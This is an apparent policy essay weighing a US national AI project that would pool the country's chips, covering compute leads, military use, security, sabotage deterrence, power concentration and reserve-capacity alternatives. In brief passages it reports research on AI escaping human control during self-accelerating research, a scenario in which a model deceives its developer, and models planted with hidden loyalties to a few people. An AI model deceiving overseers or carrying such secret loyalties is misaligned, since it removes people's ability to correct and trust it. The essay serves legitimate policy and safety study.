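The best-known official proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission wanted Congress to fund large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of nearly everyone else's. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. So although the proposal is labelled a Manhattan Project, the government would buy computing power, with priority over most other buyers, and the companies would keep their chips.

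In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the laboratories and cloud companies will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) join a government-led venture. Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private, much as Boeing does when it builds military aircraft. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, although he spends most of the chapter arguing that it is also the only sane choice.

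*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises about the power of AI believable but disputes that a state takeover must follow from them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, similarly argues that a government can involve itself deeply through defence contracts and partnerships without merging AI projects.

Federal policy in 2026 has mostly relied on partnerships. The Genesis Mission brings 15 federal agencies together with companies and the national laboratories to use AI in science, according to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission's 278 projects by July. If all that money were spent on chip time at late-November prices, it would rent about 130,000 H100e for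 a year, or 0.5% of the capacity running in the United States.

In September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October President Trump chose the national intelligence director to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which falls far short of pooling the companies' chips.

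### Whether more chips give a decisive lead

Larger training runs tend to produce better models, but it is doubtful that concentrating chips in one project would produce a decisively better one. A project that pooled every chip running in the United States would have three or four times what OpenAI is likely to have at the end of 2026. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, so having 3.5 times as many chips gives about the same advantage as 14 months of progress in methods.

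Pooling could easily slow those methods down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Suppose its methods improved only twofold a year instead of threefold. Compared with the leading company it replaced, its advantage after t years would be

3.5 × (2/3)^t

This falls to 1 after about three years, and from then on the country would have been better off leaving the companies alone. The project could instead benefit at first, because researchers from rival laboratories would see one another's unpublished methods. Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much this would help.

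Concentrating chips in one project could bring a larger advantage if AI systems can do most AI research themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The project could then use its chips to develop better methods as well as to do larger training runs, and a modest lead in chips could keep growing.

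The possibility of self-accelerating research is the best argument that computing power could be decisive, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who started such research at full speed, with today's safeguards, would probably lose control of it. Anyone who uses this argument to support a national project therefore also has to explain how the project would stay in control.

### From a better model to a stronger military

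In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could decide a military conflict, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on them. It might have much better drones, or a cyberweapon that could wreck another state's infrastructure. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat the nuclear deterrent, for example by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missile fired in return.

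Most of these weapons need factories, sensors and testing as well as a design. China's difficulty in organising drone production for a war shows how much this can matter. A year's lead in models could end before the weapons were ready. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since a model that finds flaws in software could be useful the same day. Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems and robots will work 10 to 100 times faster than people, so manufacturing will speed up too. If so, the lead matters more, but robots on that scale don't exist yet.

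A better model also helps the armed forces only if they may use it as they wish. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence for a state project, because a government that owned its model could set its own terms of use. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so competition between companies already gave it a way around one company's restrictions.

### Whether pooling is faster

Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would bring forward the growth in computing power by about a year. Vetting staff, arranging a lawful set-aside and linking the sites would use up some of that year. If merging took nine months, the project would start its first very large run only about three months before the leading company could have. Later runs would keep more of the lead, provided the pooled computing power kept growing as fast as the companies' own would have.

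The original Manhattan Project started slowly, as Aschenbrenner points out. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only about $6,000 for research, and an American committee ignored a crucial British report for months. The full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government should start early on AI. One could just as reasonably conclude that a national project might waste its first two years. That delay would be longer than the lead the project is supposed to provide.

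### What happens to the next chips

Companies buy chips because they expect to decide how to use them and to keep the profits. If a government takes over existing chips, companies may buy fewer in the future or build new data centers abroad.

At current growth rates, even a moderate drop in investment would greatly reduce how much computing power the United States has a year later. About 25 million H100e are running in the country now. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 62 million in a year. If fear of another takeover cut growth to 1.5-fold, it would reach about 37 million. The difference of 25 million H100e is as much as the government would have taken over.

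A supporter could reply that the government would pay full market compensation or guarantee purchases of new chips, which would remove much of investors' fear of seizure. But the government would then be replacing private investment that Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Taking chips would not be cheap once the cost of keeping the supply growing is included.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He adds that the country would lose the discoveries that come from companies trying different things. This objection is strongest while nobody knows which methods will work best, and weaker against a project that rents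 chips for one run and then returns them.

### Whether a state project would be more secure

*IV. The Project* treats security as almost enough on its own to justify a state project. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company cannot vet and monitor its researchers, or guard its buildings, well enough to withstand China's intelligence services. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, describing all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. If that is right, China could gain much of the benefit of a larger training run by stealing the trained model.

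Forethought agrees that one project would probably be harder to steal from, because there would be fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But thieves would also have more reason to try, and to start early. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. It has not yet taken even the simpler steps, such as requiring background checks at every large AI data centre.

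State secrecy has failed before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

The layout of a pooled run raises security problems that are mostly missing from these arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a compound in the American desert that would be easy to see from space and easy to strike. No single site has enough power for the existing chips, so a pooled run would have to span many. Destroying one site might then only slow the run, because the newest distributed methods let the other sites continue. But every site and cable would give attackers another way in, and a saboteur who got into one site could send subtly corrupted updates that spread to every copy of the model.

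### How a rival might respond

China would probably respond if the United States pooled its chips to gain military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues' central argument is that no major power can accept a rival's bid for such dominance. If the project succeeded, the owner's rivals would be at its mercy, and if the owner lost control of the model, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes.

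*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack cooling systems and nearby power plants, and finally the data centres. Building underground would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and the site would still have staff to bribe and networks to hack.

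The imbalance in chips is one reason China might steal the model or sabotage the training run. Even with full mobilisation, China has too few chips to match an American national project with its own hardware, and theft or sabotage would take far fewer resources than competing. A presidential order to pool the country's chips would also give a rival a more definite event to react to than a company growing fourfold a year.

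Whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace is much less certain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security, which supporters promise, could make covert sabotage nearly impossible. A state that wanted to stop a project would then have only missiles left, which could make a violent response more likely and would make any crisis far more dangerous.

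Past cases support parts of the theory. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel used malicious software against Iran's. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that a state will attack such buildings in wartime. None of these cases shows that a nuclear power would bomb another nuclear power's data centres in peacetime to stop a training run.

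### Who would control the project

Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor able to understand its systems and expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also have much closer ties to the president than several companies would.

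Aschenbrenner thinks the opposite is true. He argues that the government already has enough force to seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries, whereas the head of an AI company faces no comparable restraints.

Those restraints work because a president needs many people's help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only them. A few people could hide a loyalty to themselves in a model that others trust, or keep the most capable systems for themselves. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner makes almost the same point about companies, writing that an executive planning a coup would not need the laboratory's staff once AI had replaced most of them. The same would be true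 in a state laboratory.

A well-designed project could reduce the danger, for instance by having the Senate confirm key officials and by letting many companies sell services based on its models. Forethought worries that a powerful project could later ignore these policies. As a monopoly, it would not lose customers to a competitor if it stopped selling good products.

### "AI 2027" as a test case

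*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might happen if a state pooled its chips. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company finds that its best model is deceiving it and slows development. China catches up, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the chips of five trailing companies to the leader.

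| Step in the scenario | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By late 2025 a US company has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and is building for 10²⁸ | Right about size, but most of a year too early: GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, and Colossus 2 could do 10²⁸ |
| From mid-2026 China concentrates its AI work at one huge site | Weak: China has the legal powers, but Huawei and Alibaba run separate sites, each with less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity |
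| China steals the leading model in early 2027 | Plausible, but unproven |
| The president shifts chips to the leader, raising its share of the world's stock from 20% to 50% | Possible in numbers but doubtful in law |
| AI researchers running on those chips speed up progress many times over | Uncertain, though scattered chips suit this work |
| A small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power | Follows easily from the earlier steps |

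Half the computing power running worldwide is 15 to 20 million H100e, or roughly 70% of what is running in the United States. The president could not use the Defense Production Act to make companies sell their chips to a competitor, but an order for computing time on those chips would have nearly the same effect and be more likely to survive a court challenge.

The scenario is also more realistic than the plan for one giant training run because its pooled chips mostly run experiments and AI systems that do research. This work can be spread across separate data centres, so the project would not need to link millions of chips for pre-training.

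It also argues for pooling on safety grounds, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and fix a dangerous model. Aschenbrenner likewise wants a lead large enough to "spend" on safety. Forethought doubts that leaders would use it that way, because a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The evidence can't settle this disagreement about how politicians would behave under pressure.

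### If a few companies keep the chips

Capacity would still be concentrated without a national project, since five companies own 71% of it. Some of the dangers of a national project apply to these companies too. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of leading AI companies with the US president, who alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. One executive can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility, but misleading as a guide to AI policy in general.

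The comparison is also awkward for supporters of a national project, because their plan would probably give control of the most powerful AI system to the person who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

Secret loyalties are also a risk with companies, because an executive could hide one in a model that a government agency then buys. Foreign attack is a risk too, because a site preparing for a company's largest training run looks much the same from a satellite as one preparing for a government's. Companies can also make strategic choices that voters never see, such as which governments to supply or where to build. One such choice led to G42 owning the chips at Stargate UAE.

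Other dangers are smaller when competing companies hold the capacity. Companies can't arrest people or command troops, and a government can regulate them, tax them and buy from their competitors. Their rivals can inspect their products and hire their dissatisfied staff. Companies also have a strong reason to sell access to good models, and their investors don't have to fear a government takeover. But companies race one another, and any of them may cut corners on safety to release first. Forethought thinks regulation could limit this, partly because companies also compete to look responsible.

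That balance depends on several companies competing, and very large runs could reduce their number. Renting the 29 million H100e needed to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would cost about $300 billion at late-November prices. Forethought reasons that a second developer has an incentive to enter if total revenue is more than double the cost of training, which for this run means more than $600 billion. Falling chip prices will lower that threshold by 2030, but at today's prices the market might well support only one such project.

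Forethought suggests that if one company got far ahead, the state could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The state could also require it to sell competitors the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective FLOP, meaning FLOP adjusted for better methods. Effective FLOP has been growing about ninefold a year through bigger runs and better methods, so buyers would be roughly a year behind.

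Calls for public ownership of AI companies have grown in 2026, though often for reasons other than military strength. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. R Street Institute reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and that senior Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

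Government stakes in AI companies would do little to pool computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so owning half of their shares would give the government votes on how they use those chips, but cloud companies would still own the chips. The government would also gain a financial interest in the success of companies it is supposed to regulate.

### Standby contracts, reserved shares and public data centres

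The United States can use private aircraft in military emergencies through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s. Airlines promise planes and crews, and in return they can compete for the military's peacetime transport business. The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times: for the Gulf War, the Iraq war in 2003, and the evacuation from Afghanistan in August 2021, when it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines.

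A similar scheme for chips would need a better reward, because the Pentagon buys far less cloud computing than the leading laboratories do. The government would probably have to pay a retainer. Keeping a million H100e on call at 10% of the normal rent would cost about $3.8 billion a year, and using all of them for 100 days would cost another $10 billion.

Cloud companies could meet the promise with machines they already rent at a discount to customers who accept interruptions. Those customers would have agreed to the risk in advance, unlike customers displaced by a priority order. The companies could plan together under the Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements. They would also need regular drills to find out before a crisis whether the military's software runs on the reserved chips.

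Congress could instead require owners of large sites to keep a small share of their capacity available for public work at market prices. Five per cent of the chips running in the United States is about 1.25 million H100e, several times what the Pentagon would likely need for everyday services, intelligence and specialised models. In 100 days at 8-bit precision, those chips could complete a training run of 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than eight times the size of Astra's. The reserve would grow automatically with the industry. But the shortage would worsen if the chips stood idle most of the time, so owners would need permission to rent them out between government jobs.

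Publicly owned data centres would give the state the firmest control and would not displace other users once they were running. Enough Nvidia B300 chips to supply a million H100e would cost about $17 billion at late-2025 prices, before buildings and power. That is 4% of the capacity now running in America, but it would be only 1.6% a year later if the total grew 2.5-fold, so public sites suit steady secret work better than an attempt to stay at the frontier.

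Forethought describes a narrower central project that would do only pre-training and safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This division of work suits the hardware fairly well, because pre-training is the stage that most needs very large numbers of well-connected chips. The project could return the companies' chips after a few months. The plan could fail at the handover, because a government that had just trained the world's most capable model might decide to keep it.

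Several governments could also run a project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores whether such a project would be desirable and what form would be best. Aschenbrenner favours a coalition of democracies, modelled on the secret 1943 agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Allies would add few chips, but they would have bargaining power because nobody can build the next generation of AI chips without the factories and machine makers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.
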